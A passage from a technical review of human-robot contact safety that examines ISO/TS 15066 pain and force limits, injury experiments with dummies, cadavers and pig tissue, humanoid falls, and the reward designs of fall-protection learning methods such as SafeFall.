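Increasing the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² therefore does not raise the permitted force for the face or hand. For the breastbone, it raises the limit from 120 to 140 N, which allows the robot to move 17% faster.

Pressure is rarely uniform across a real contact, which changes the area at which the force limit becomes stricter than the pressure limit. If the peak pressure stayed at six times the average, roughly as it was on the fingertip in Mainz, the hand's pressure limit would be the stricter one up to about 4.4 cm². Rounding or padding a hard edge can then allow a higher speed over a wider range of areas than dividing the force limit by the pressure limit suggests. Uneven pressure also makes it dangerous to calculate a force by multiplying a pressure limit by an area. For the median fingertip in Mainz, this would give about 350 N, but the volunteers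 reported pain at 58 N.

### Slow pressing and fast impacts

In the Mainz study, a force of 58 N took about 12 seconds to build up. In the free-hand example, the force rises to 97 N in 4 ms, nearly 5,000 times as fast, so the study's results may not apply to it.

ISO accounted for this by doubling the limits for sustained contact to get the limits for brief contact. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, described the doubling as a scaling factor in a presentation on the limits, and found too few suitable impact studies with volunteers to set limits from the literature. A higher limit for brief contact is well supported. Behrens and Pliske cite several earlier experiments in which people tolerated much higher forces in an impact than in slow clamping before they felt pain. A factor of exactly two is harder to defend, because the same factor applies to a fingertip, a shin and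 an abdomen.

Behrens and Pliske ran three studies between 2015 and 2019 to measure pain limits, with groups of 10 to 40 volunteers. For the impact tests, they used a pendulum with a top speed of 1.25 m/s and raised the speed in steps as small as 0.01 m/s until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before the impact. Straps and cushions held the struck body part in a rigid socket, so the tests represent a brief impact on a body part that cannot recoil.

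The team used a small metal probe to find pressure limits and a larger foam-covered one to find force limits. They did not test the neck muscle, because a blow there can affect nerves that control vital functions and make a person faint. Behrens and Pliske consider the data sufficient for a verified set of limits and call most of the limits in the 2016 specification provisional.

Doyeon Han and colleagues also tested volunteers, and in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) they distinguished the point where pain begins from the most pain a person will bear. At one point on the body, pain onset ranged from 7 N/cm² at the 5th percentile to 104 N/cm² at the 95th. In 2024 they ran controlled impacts that, according to Zanella and colleagues, measured force thresholds directly under collision conditions.

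These experiments address the objection about slow pressing better than any scaling factor can, but they do not remove the variation between people. Even with a better average for impacts, a designer must still decide how many people may feel pain at the limit, and ISO's choice of the 75th percentile is lenient.

Zanella and colleagues argue that pain normally begins before injury, which makes pain a cautious standard. A robot that occasionally causes brief pain at work, and very rarely a bruise, may be acceptable. This is a reasonable defence of the limits, but it is more convincing for the pressure limits than for the force limits, which did not come from the pain study.

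### One collision, several readings

The specification's conflicting definitions of contact matter most when a robot hits a trapped hand and immediately springs back. The sustained limit of 140 N seems to apply because the hand cannot recoil, but the contact is also brief, which suggests the 280 N limit.

Kirschner and colleagues worked through the possible readings in 2022 with four commercial arms. If the designer treats the impact as transient and uses the mass of a free hand, a UR10e may move at 1.25 m/s. If the designer keeps the 280 N force limit but treats the hand as immovable, the speed limit is 0.28 m/s. They did not test the higher speed on a hand because they expected forces above the 500 N that their measuring device could take.

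At the slower speeds, which should have kept the force to 280 N, the device recorded between 228 and 427 N. The highest value came from a Techman TM5 near the centre of its workspace, but the same robot at the same speed produced only 292 N further out. Using the calculated effective mass did not keep the force to 280 N on the Franka, the one arm that could be tested this way, which produced 413 N and 347 N in the two positions. For contact with the back, the formula mostly predicted more force than the device recorded.

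Kirschner and colleagues recommend that designers use a map of measured forces for each robot, rather than the formula, to predict impacts on a trapped hand. A designer could look up a likely safe speed on the map and confirm it with a few tests.

In DGUV's own practical reading, a tester checking a clamping contact compares the lasting force with the sustained limit and any initial peak with the doubled limit. In the 3 kg example, the clamped hand is struck at 0.5 m/s and receives a peak of 237 N. This contact would pass on force under DGUV's reading if the arm's force then dropped below 140 N. Zanella and colleagues apply the sustained limit to the whole clamped contact, so it would fail under their stricter method.

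### People and contacts outside the limits

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. The researchers excluded pregnant women, people with diabetes, bleeding disorders, weakened bones or chronic pain, and anyone taking painkillers or blood thinners. Some people declined because they were afraid of pain. Muttray and colleagues argue that workers who choose to work beside robots are probably also less afraid of minor knocks. That is plausible for a factory, but they warn against applying the results to people who are ill.

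No children took part. A child's face can be at the height of an adult's waist, where a robot's designer might have used the looser limits for the abdomen or hand. The DGUV guide excludes household, service and medical robots from its scope. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that acceptable limits depend on the user and the situation. They give the example of a premature infant's head or airway, for which limits would need separate evidence.

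The Mainz team also did not press on the eyes, the larynx or women's breasts. They skipped the feet because industrial workers wear safety shoes, which people at home usually don't wear.

Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 considers only blunt contact, so its limits do not apply to sharp tools, and that designers following it must avoid sharp contact in all cases. Behrens and colleagues consider the pressure limits valid only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body, because the Mainz probe clamped the body in this way. Muttray and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied pain from clamping by soft objects.

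The pain limits also don't account for repeated contact. The bruises in Mainz appeared only from the second round of measurements onward, which suggests that minor damage accumulates. The researchers considered this unimportant in a factory, where someone would investigate the first clamping accident before it could happen again. But a robot that is still learning may repeat the same contact dozens of times in an hour. Zanella and colleagues raise a related concern that hours of moderate load in shared tasks, such as carrying a table with a robot, could strain muscles and joints without any collision.

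A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a standard on contact between people and moving machine parts, sorts contacts into five groups by type and frequency. These contacts include sliding ones, which rub the skin as well as press on it. For the mildest group of impacts, the draft limits the energy to 0.18 J per square centimetre.

### Robots that can fall over

A humanoid can hurt someone by falling on them. If a 60 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 290 J. In the spring model, the 280 N impact limit for the chest corresponds to 1.6 J of transferred energy. Much of the fall's energy would go into the floor or the robot's own joints, but the impact would stay within the chest limit only if less than 1% of the energy reached the person.

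The usual protective measure is to stop the robot and cut its power. This normally makes a fixed arm safer, but it can make a balancing robot more dangerous because the robot falls down without power.

ISO's working group was still drafting a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, at the end of 2025. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of key safety standards in research lags behind the technology. For a humanoid's hand or forearm, a designer can still use the limits in ISO/TS 15066, with the effective mass of the whole moving body behind the contact. A fall will almost certainly exceed those limits, and they offer no other useful guidance on falls.

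### From a table row to a cost

Suppose an engineer is training an arm to place parts on a bench where a worker's fingers could be trapped. The limits for the hand apply, and the lowest values for sustained pressing are a force of 140 N and a pressure of 190 N/cm². The arm measures force but not pressure, so the engineer first has to press the gripper against a measuring device with a pressure film to find out how much pressure it produces at a given force. If an edge of the gripper reaches 190 N/cm² at a total force of 60 N, the force threshold is 60 N instead of 140 N.

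The next correction is for the robot's own sensor. DGUV requires testers to sample the device at least 1,000 times a second and apply a 100 Hz low-pass filter, so the limits apply to a signal processed that way. If the arm's sensor reads 20% lower than the device in the same contacts, the threshold in the training program should be 48 N.

The engineer can now use the threshold in a yes-or-no cost, or keep more information by using the margin that Pagliarani and colleagues define:

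margin = 1 − F / Fₘₐₓ

The margin is the fraction of the limit that remains, so a reading of 36 N against a limit of 48 N gives a margin of 0.25, and a reading of 60 N gives −0.25. A program can use the margin to compare contacts on different body parts. Under the basic force limits, a 65 N contact has a margin of zero on the face but more than 0.5 on the hand. The program can calculate a similar margin for pressure or energy and penalise whichever is smallest.

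Pagliarani and colleagues also suggest allowing for uncertainty before the robot acts. The program predicts a low percentile of the smallest margin that an action will produce, and the robot takes the action only if this value is above zero. If the program uses the 5th percentile, the true margin should fall below the prediction in at most 5% of validation trials.

The robot can also use the threshold to limit its speed before contact. For a clamped hand and an effective mass of 3 kg, a true force of 60 N corresponds to an approach speed of about 0.13 m/s. Given the errors that Kirschner and colleagues measured, the engineer should check this speed on the real arm. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that such checks take just over five hours for three contact points and two body parts. That is too long to repeat after every policy update, so testing a fixed speed limit once and letting the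 policy learn within it is more practical.

A contact above the threshold roughly exceeds the load at which most healthy adults would report pain from slow pressing. This does not give the probability of an injury, and a contact at 47 N may still hurt a sensitive person. The margin measures only how far the force exceeds the limit, so a margin of −2 is not known to be twice as harmful as −1.

In the standard, the threshold is a limit that no foreseeable contact may exceed, but when it is used as a learning cost, a constraint budget allows some contacts to exceed it. A policy that had learned to stay below 48 N also would not qualify the robot for a higher speed limit, because DGUV tells testers to disregard any limit on force or speed that is not a designated safety function and to assume the highest values the robot could otherwise reach. A safety function has to keep working after a single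 fault, and nobody can guarantee that learned behavior will.

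## What injury experiments show

Volunteers can report when pressing begins to hurt, but researchers cannot ask them to accept a broken jaw or a cut finger, so they study injuries mostly with crash-test dummies, human cadavers and animal tissue. These experiments test how well force, speed and energy predict harm.

### Robot crash tests

In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) used crash-test methods from the car industry. At the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, they drove a 14 kg lightweight arm into a standard dummy at speeds between 0.2 and 2 m/s and measured the loads on the dummy's head, neck and chest. They then drove three industrial arms, the largest weighing 2,350 kg, into a simplified copy of the dummy's head.

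Their main measure for the head was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which car engineers calculate from the head's acceleration during a crash:

HIC = largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Times are in seconds and acceleration is in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity. A program tries every time window up to a maximum length, here 36 ms, and keeps the highest result. European car-safety ratings put values below 650 in the best band and values above 1,000 in the worst.

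The exponent makes HIC rise steeply with speed. If a blow brings a resting head to 2 m/s in 10 ms at a steady rate, the acceleration is 20.4 g and the HIC is about 19. Bringing it to 10 m/s in the same time takes 102 g and gives an HIC of about 1,050. Most robot arms cannot reach 10 m/s, which is a slow speed for a car crash test.

According to Haddadin and colleagues, two influential robotics papers from 2004 calculated the HIC with acceleration in m/s² instead of g. That mistake makes the result about 300 times too high.

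With the correct units, the robots had very low scores. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the highest estimated probability of a serious head injury was about 0.15%. The largest robot reached a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) of 246 at 3.7 m/s, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6%. In *The “DLR Crash Report”*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues also placed robots of very different weights in the lowest injury band at up to 2 m/s, and recommended standard crash tests so that engineers could compare robots.

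A robot weighing more than two tonnes is hardly worse than one weighing 235 kg. The collision model gave a similar result for a free hand. Being hit by a very heavy robot at 2 m/s is much like walking into a wall at that speed. An effective mass of 17 kg already produces 90% of the force that an infinitely heavy robot would produce on a free head.

The lightweight arm also hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and 1.5 m/s on the head, without injuring them. This is direct evidence about a living person, but only from one volunteer and one blunt impactor.

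An impact with a low HIC can still fracture facial bones, even when the head is free to move. The impacts on the dummies produced forces in the kilonewton range, enough to fracture some facial bones. In simulations with the least favourable published bone data, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 m/s could break every skull and facial bone in the study except the frontal bone in the forehead.

### Clamped heads and chests

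The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) does not register the danger when a robot slowly presses a head against a wall. The head hardly accelerates, so the HIC stays near zero while the force rises until a bone breaks. This gap is serious because Vorndamme and colleagues attribute most real injuries from robots, and especially deaths, to crushing after the first impact.

Haddadin and colleagues simulated impacts at 2 m/s on a clamped head, with each robot braking as hard as it could after contact.

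| Robot | Effective mass | Force on upper jaw | Force on forehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight arm, 14 kg | 4 kg | 1.2 kN, fracture | 3.5 kN, no fracture |
| Small industrial arm, 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN, fracture | 6.9 kN, fracture |
| Medium industrial arm, 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN, fracture | 16.3 kN, fracture |
| Large industrial arm, 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN, fracture | 86.3 kN, fracture |

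As with the clamped hand, mass matters far more here than in a free impact. The jaw forces for the three lighter robots closely match the collision model's formula, v√(mk), with a jaw stiffness of 100 N/mm.

The team considered 1 m/s safe for the lightweight arm. At that speed, the arm would put about 0.6 kN on a clamped upper jaw, only slightly less than the 0.66 kN at which they assumed the jaw breaks. They also warned that fracture data from cadavers vary widely and do not apply to children or elderly people.

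The chest experiments used the compression criterion, which measures how far the chest is pushed in, and the viscous criterion, which also accounts for how fast. Compression and contact force both indicated worse injuries with heavier robots. The viscous criterion mattered only for the largest robot, because the others compressed the chest too slowly.

A light arm can also be dangerous when it is almost fully stretched. Straightening the last bend in the elbow moves the gripper very little, so modest motor torque can produce a very large force along the arm, much as a person can push harder with nearly straight legs. If the lightweight arm were perfectly rigid, it could break the upper jaw of a clamped head when contact began as much as 27 cm before the arm was straight. A program that stopped the arm when contact torque reached 10% of the maximum would reduce this distance to about 2 cm.

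In a fuller simulation with flexible joints and a 2% threshold, collision detection kept the force below the fracture level everywhere. It did not help in fast, free impacts, even when an accelerometer triggered the robot's reaction almost instantly. A cost based on approach speed or kinetic energy would miss the stretched-arm case, because the gripper barely moves while the motors supply the energy.

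### How much energy breaks a bone

Researchers have also measured injury by energy. They load a piece of bone until it fails and add up the force over the distance it deforms, which gives the energy to failure. If the force rises in proportion to the deformation, this energy is half the peak force times the deformation at failure. An upper jaw that breaks at 660 N with a stiffness of 100 N/mm has deformed by 6.6 mm and absorbed about 2.2 J.

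Energy has one advantage over force, because a single energy threshold might apply to both slow and fast loading of the same bone. In the skull experiments that Zanella and colleagues review, energy to failure changed relatively little with loading rate, while peak force and stress varied more.

A single limit on impact energy would not suit every bone. Haddadin and colleagues cite drop tests with cadaver heads in which fractures rarely occurred below 50 J. Impacts of 50 to 100 J caused simple linear fractures or worse, and those above 200 J also damaged blood vessels. A limit of 50 J would be more than 20 times the 2.2 J that can break the upper jaw.

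The impact energy needed to fracture even a single bone is uncertain. In one experiment, foreheads fractured at 37 J, but a worst-case model predicts a fracture at only 10 J because it leaves out how gradually the force builds up at the start of a real impact.

These data also predict mild injuries poorly. Zanella and colleagues trace most energy thresholds to cadavers, dummies and reconstructed accidents. Cadavers don't bruise the way living people do, and dummies don't bruise at all. Reconstructions are based on accidents that someone thought worth investigating, so they probably include few minor impacts.

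Research on the hand has the same gap. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) list nine studies of pain onset, two of bone fracture and only one of bruising. They found little research on edged objects, so they started their own database.

### Edges and points on a hand that cannot move

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues dropped weighted metal shapes onto pig toes and chicken drumsticks, as stand-ins for a human hand held in place. They used three shapes, all with sharp 90° corners or edges: a wedge, a tetrahedron and a sheet 1.5 mm thick. The masses ranged from about 0.5 to 8 kg and the speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s. The team carried out 351 impacts on 117 pig toes and 117 impacts on 39 drumsticks. After each impact, they examined the skin and then cut the specimen open to look for damage to muscle and bone.

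Pig toes resemble fingers in structure, but heat-treating the carcasses toughens the skin. The team added chicken because its skin is thinner than that of a human hand. But chicken bones are hollow and broke in many tests, so they are a poor guide to fractures in people.

The table gives the force on the pig toes, as a mean and standard deviation for each type of injury.

| Shape | Skin imprint | Skin cut | Bone injury |
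|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 498 ± 389 N | 1,279 ± 772 N | None |
| Pointed tetrahedron | 197 ± 192 N | 496 ± 391 N | 796 ± 531 N |
| Sheet | 350 ± 351 N | 860 ± 448 N | 1,469 ± 346 N |

At an average force of about 500 N, the wedge left only an imprint, but the tetrahedron caused a cut. Force is therefore a poor predictor of cuts unless the impactor's shape is known. The forces also varied widely for each shape, partly because the specimens and impact locations differed.

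The tetrahedron cut chicken skin at an average of 78 N, below the 140 N pain limit for sustained pressing on a hand. A cost function based only on that force limit could therefore treat a cut as acceptable. Human skin may well be tougher than chicken skin, however.

The researchers also related the injuries to mass and speed, which a robot can control before contact. The last two rows of this table come from tests in which a real robot pushed an object into a pig toe against a wooden wall.

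| Object | Effective mass | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed tetrahedron | 0.6 kg or more | Above 1.0 m/s | Muscle injuries |
| Sheet | 2.6 kg | Above 1.0 m/s | Bone injuries |
| Screwdriver | 1.5 kg | 0.1 m/s | 16 hits, 8 imprints, no open or deep injury |
| Edge of a circuit board | 1.9 kg | 0.2 m/s | 13 hits, 13 imprints, no open or deep injury |

Injury experiments indicate that a robot can hit a trapped hand with an edged or pointed object at less than 0.5 m/s without causing an open wound or damaging muscle or bone. For some masses, the speed could be as high as 1.0 m/s.

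A speed of 0.5 m/s should not be treated as a general limit. In their later study, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues describe the same data more cautiously. The masses that left only imprints were mostly below 4 kg, and speeds of 0.25 m/s or more easily cut the skin. The team had also used the database to choose speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 m/s for the screwdriver and circuit board.

The database also has only three tests for each combination of conditions. If an impact injures the hand 60% of the time, about one in 16 sets of three tests will still show no injury. The database is useful for finding dangerous combinations, but an entry with no injury is weak evidence of safety.

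### The same shapes on a free hand

In the second study, the pig-foot experiment mentioned earlier, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues built two pendulums. One carried a pig toe or the middle part of a pig's foot and had an effective mass of either 2.6 or 6.4 kg, to represent different amounts of the arm moving with the hand. The other represented the robot. It had an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg, carried one of the same three metal shapes, and struck the specimen at nominal speeds between 0.25 and 2 m/s.

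The 720 impacts caused 333 skin cuts and 19 deeper injuries to tendon or bone. The table gives the estimated probability of a cut if the robot stays below each speed limit.

| Arm mass and shape | Up to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 kg, wedge | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.6 kg, tetrahedron | 54.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 2.6 kg, sheet | 40.6% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 6.4 kg, wedge | 31.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
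| 6.4 kg, tetrahedron | 62.7% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| 6.4 kg, sheet | 39.6% | 6.3% | 0% |

The probability of a tendon or bone injury was at most 4.7% at speeds up to 2 m/s, and no such injuries occurred at 1 m/s or below. There were no complete fractures, unlike in the first study. For every shape, the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high as when the hand could not move.

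Slowing down clearly helps, but 0.5 m/s is not safe for every shape. At that speed, the pointed tetrahedron still cut the pig skin in about one in six impacts with the heavier arm. The researchers consider the differences in results between the two arm masses minor, given how much pig skin varies, but a designer who does not know how much of a person's arm will move should use the worse of the two results.

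The wedge and sheet did less damage to the middle of the foot, which represents the back of the hand, than to the toes, which represent fingers. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues estimate that a robot able to tell a hand from a finger could in theory move up to eight times as fast, if skin imprints are acceptable.

The force measurements in this study are less reliable than the speed measurements. The force sensor's official range ended at 500 N, close to the average force for a cut, and it took only 300 readings per second. In an impact lasting 8 ms, it could underestimate the peak force by about a fifth. The researchers advise against comparing these forces with those from the first study.

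In both studies, the shapes struck the skin head-on. A blade that slides as it presses may cut at a lower force, but neither database covers sliding contact.

### Why a blade cuts at the energy a pad can deliver safely

If a contact puts 0.1 J into a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the spring model gives a peak force of √(2 × 75,000 × 0.1), or about 122 N. Over a 4 cm² pad, the average pressure is 31 N/cm². If the edge of a 1.5 mm sheet delivers the same force across a finger 1 cm wide, the contact area is 0.15 cm² and the pressure is about 820 N/cm².

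In practice, the sheet would sink in further and the peak force would be lower, but the load would still fall on a small area of skin. Skin tears where the local stress exceeds its strength, even if the rest of the hand is barely loaded. Haddadin and colleagues therefore recommend assessing cuts by energy density, which is the energy divided by the contact area. In this example, it is 0.025 J/cm² for the pad and 0.67 J/cm² for the sheet.

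The lightweight arm caused no injury when it hit the volunteer's chest at 2.7 m/s, with an energy of about 15 J if its effective mass was 4 kg. The pointed tetrahedron, with a mass of only 0.6 kg, damaged muscle in trapped pig toes at speeds above 1 m/s, which corresponds to energies above about 0.3 J. The contact shape does not explain the whole difference, because a chest and a toe differ in many ways. But ContactRL also caps energy at 0.3 J, and that cap would offer little protection if the robot held something sharp.

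### Comparing the signals

No single signal predicts every injury. In *Collision Analysis and Safety Evaluation using a Collision Model*, Mansfeld and Haddadin use a simulation to convert a robot's mass, speed and surface curvature into several injury measures, including HIC for the head, compression for the chest, and forces and torques for the neck. The table below compares simpler signals that a learning program could use. The ratings for blunt impact, clamping and cutting are judgements based on the experiments and the collision model. Injury data for repeated contact are scarce, so those ratings are based mainly on how each signal accumulates from one contact to the next.

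| Signal | Blunt impact on a free body part | Clamping | Cutting | Repeated contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision count | Does not measure severity | Does not measure severity | Does not measure severity | Counts contacts, not damage |
| Speed at impact | Good for robots much heavier than the body part | Poor unless mass is known; misses slow pressing | Useful for one known tool and mass | Needs a separate count |
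| Robot's kinetic energy | Overrates heavy robots | Good for the impact; misses later pushing | Poor unless the shape is known | Can be summed, but has no injury scale |
| Transferred energy | Good for a known bone | Good if it includes work by the motors | Poor without contact area | Can be summed, but has no injury scale |
| Peak force | Good for a known bone | Good for a known bone | Poor unless the shape is known | Misses repetition |
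| Impulse | Poor, because it ignores stiffness | Shows prolonged pressing, but not whether it injures | Poor | Can be summed, but mixes gentle and hard contacts |
| HIC | Predicts severe head injury only | Misses crushing | Misses cuts | Misses accumulated damage |
| Peak pressure or energy density | Good for skin, poor for deeper injury | Misses crushing by a large surface | Best of these, but thresholds are scarce | Needs a separate count |

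For a blunt gripper, peak force is probably the best single choice if the program has a limit for the body part at risk. For a robot that handles tools, a force cost also needs information about the tool. The program could store a measured speed limit for each object and switch limits when the robot picks one up. This is easier than measuring pressure during an impact, because a wrist force sensor cannot detect whether the load passes through a flat handle or the tip of a screwdriver.

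### Impacts by humanoids

Injury data are much scarcer for humanoids than for fixed arms. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into 12 types of accident. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 events, followed by blows from an arm or the torso, with 15. Another 12 events were crushes or pinches during handovers, and 10 were contacts with a swinging leg. Together, these four types made up 44% of the events. The counts help identify what to test, but they do not rank the accidents by harm or give the risk per hour of use.

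A falling humanoid has enough energy to cause a severe injury. The 60 kg robot in the earlier example released about 290 J as it toppled. If about a sixth of that energy reached someone's head, the impact would be in the range where cadaver skulls began to fracture.

Padding can spread the load. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests in which a 42 kg humanoid fell after slips, trips and power cuts. It reports that soft protectors reduced the area of the robot's surface with pressures above 10 MPa (1,000 N/cm²) from 675 to 143 cm². These pressures cannot be used to estimate injuries because the robot was hitting the ground, which is much harder than a person. They do suggest that padding could reduce cuts and bruises, but the robot's weight could still crush a person trapped underneath.

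Companies may have more relevant measurements, but few are public. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the humanoid maker in a US federal court, claiming it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). The suit alleges that impact tests on the company's F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). It also alleges that the impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain" (quoted in Futurism). Figure AI denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

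Even if the measurements are accurate, those ratios are not enough to predict an injury. In the studies that Haddadin and colleagues used, the upper jaw broke at about 0.66 kN, while the forehead broke at 2 to 3 kN when the contact area was small and withstood more when it was larger. Assessing the robot would require knowing how the force changed over time, the contact area, which body part the test represented and whether that part could move.

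## Damage to the robot and to objects

A robot's fall that could injure a person can also destroy the robot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, a 42 kg humanoid without padding failed after one or two hard falls. The impacts cracked its housings, damaged circuit boards, and jammed or broke actuators, which drive the joints. With padding, the robot got up from more than 30 falls in a row.

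### How contact breaks a robot

Most robot joints combine a fast motor with a gearbox that trades speed for torque. If the gear ratio is 100 and an obstacle stops a link turning at 5 radians per second, the gear teeth have to stop the motor's rotor, which is spinning at 500 radians per second. The gearing multiplies the rotor's effective inertia at the joint by 100², so a rotor with an inertia of 0.00002 kg·m² acts like one with 0.2 kg·m². Stopping it in 10 ms puts an average torque of 100 N·m through the teeth.

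Springs between the motor and the link can absorb some of this shock. *WAVE* (2025) describes a test in which a hammer struck a joint containing a worm gear and springs with a force of about 20 N, producing a torque of 2 N·m on the joint. When the joint was moving, the motor current spiked only briefly before the springs took most of the load.

A joint can also break without touching anything outside the robot. Most joints have a mechanical end stop, and a fall can throw a limb against it. If a forearm with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m² reaches its stop at 10 radians per second and halts in 5 ms, the stop must exert an average torque of 100 N·m.

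Sideways loads bend links. A sideways force of 1,000 N applied 30 cm from a joint produces a bending moment of 300 N·m there. If the joint cannot turn in that direction, the link and its bearings carry the whole moment. Cameras, laser scanners and fingers can fail under much smaller loads.

Damage from small impacts accumulates. The padding study dropped single humanoid joints from a height of 1 m, and unprotected joints failed after about 20 drops, with bent structures or jammed gears. All the drops were from the same height, so a limit on peak force would not have predicted the failure. For the walking robot in *MOBIUS* (2025), a gear-stress formula gives a fatigue life of about 280,000 load cycles at the highest walking torque. At one such load per second, the gear would last about 78 hours. A wear cost could therefore count each of these loads as 1/280,000 of a gear, and harder loads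 as more.

### Three loads on one elbow

A force sensor in the robot's skin measures contact force. Motor torque is the turning effort the motor produces. The joint reaction force is the force one link passes to the next through the bearings and frame. These three can differ greatly, as this elbow example shows. The first two rows ignore the arm's weight and acceleration.

| Event | Contact force on the forearm or hand | Torque about the elbow | Force through the elbow's bearings |
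|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lands on a straight arm | 1,000 N | 0 | 1,000 N |
| Robot lands on a bent arm, with the elbow 20 cm from the line of force | 1,000 N | 200 N·m | 1,000 N |
| Forearm swings into its end stop, 2 cm from the axis | 0 | 100 N·m | About 5,000 N |

A penalty on contact force treats both landings the same and misses the impact at the end stop. A penalty on motor torque misses the straight-arm landing, because the force passes through the elbow's axis and produces no torque for the motor to resist. Detecting all three events requires the joint reaction force, which few robots can measure but a simulator can calculate.

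### SafeFall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used all three kinds of load to train a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, to fall with less damage. A small neural network detects from the robot's motion when a fall has become unavoidable, and a separate policy then takes over from the walking controller.

To train the predictor, they simulated 81,920 walks with disturbances such as slips, pushes, sensor noise and control delays. They labelled the first two thirds of each recording as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and ignored the ambiguous part in between. When they labelled the last 0.2 seconds as falling, the predictor gave an average of 0.41 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.06% of stable states.

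The falling policy's penalty for impact is a weighted sum of three terms:

contact = average of wᵢ max(0, fᵢ − mᵢg) + 0.3 × the largest wᵢ max(0, fᵢ − mᵢg)

joint reaction = sum of |Fⱼ − Fⱼ,limit|

torque = sum of max(0, τⱼ/τⱼ,rated − 1)

In the contact term, fᵢ is the force on body part i, mᵢg is that part's weight, and the average covers only the parts in contact. The weighting factor wᵢ is 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. If only one part touches the ground, a 1,000 N impact on the torso gives a cost of 650, while a 10 N touch on the head gives 13,000. Spreading the torso's load equally over two parts with a factor of 0.5 halves the cost.

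The joint term compares the reaction force with the joint's mechanical limit. As printed, it penalizes a force below the limit as much as one the same distance above it, so the formula is probably missing a rule to ignore forces within the limit. The torque term compares the external torque on each joint with the motor's rating. It excludes the torque the motor produces, so it measures the load the impact puts on the actuator.

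Meng and colleagues also had to remove false contact forces. The simulator represents each link with a simplified shape, and the shapes of neighbouring links can overlap slightly where the real parts fit together. The physics engine then pushes them apart with an enormous force that does not exist on the real robot. A policy trained on these forces might learn to avoid bending its elbow instead of protecting its head. The program therefore discards contact forces between neighbouring links and uses the joint reaction force to detect real collisions between them.

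Training took 280 hours of GPU time over two stages. In the first stage, the simulated robot had simplified collision shapes and fell from random poses slightly above the ground. In the second stage, it had its full collision shapes and started from states that the predictor had classified as falling. The policy receives only joint readings and motion-sensor data, because the real robot has no force sensors to measure the loads used in the reward.

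The table gives the average peak loads in more than 5,000 simulated falls for a robot that kept trying to walk, one that switched its joints to passive damping, and one that used SafeFall.

| | Kept walking | Damped joints | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 4,036 N | 3,138 N | 1,279 N |
| Joint reaction force | 4,096 N | 2,844 N | 1,361 N |
| Joint torque | 613 N·m | 304 N·m | 132 N·m |
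| Highest torque relative to rating | 12.5 times | 5.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Contact with protected parts | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

SafeFall's headline reductions of 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque are relative to the robot that kept walking. Compared with damping, a more sensible alternative, the reductions are still large, at 59% and 57%. The second training stage was essential, because after the first stage alone 43% of falls still involved contact with protected parts. The experiments do not separate the effects of the three load terms, so they do not show how much the joint reaction force added.

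On the real G1, the researchers tested pushes, a step off a 30 cm platform and a trip while running at 3 m/s. In the motion capture data, the peak impulse over 100 ms was 22% lower with SafeFall (286 N·s) than with damping (367 N·s). Both values look too high, because the G1 weighs about 35 kg and 286 N·s would change its speed by about 8 m/s, roughly twice what a fall from standing should produce. The comparison may still be valid if the same error affects both values.

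The paper also reports that SafeFall prevented all sensor damage, but it gives no record of inspections, repairs or broken parts with and without the method. The evidence for reduced damage is therefore a large reduction in load in simulation and a smaller one on hardware.

### The self-protective falling study

Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same type of robot with a different set of costs. They evaluated each fall with three measures:

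- Contact force on each body part.
- Kinetic energy of each body part, as a sign of the damage it could do if it hit something.
- Speed toward the end stop when a joint is in the last 5% of its range. They call this "actuation impulse", though it is a speed and does not include the limb's inertia. A wrist and a leg that reach their stops at the same speed get the same score.

The training reward subtracts 0.001 times the sum of squared contact forces, 0.02 times the force on the head, torso and pelvis, and 7.25 times the squared speed of any joint that is moving further past its limit. It also penalizes the speed of the robot's base and abrupt or excessive motor effort. It has no term for joint reaction force.

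The extra penalty for impacts to the critical parts (the head, torso and pelvis) is surprisingly small. If forces are in newtons and a part has a weight of 1 in the general term, a 1,000 N impact adds 1,000 points to the penalty through that term and only 20 more if the part is critical. The policy still learned to protect the critical parts. The robot braced with its arms bent so that the upper arm, forearm and ground formed a triangle, and it spread its legs to lower its body.

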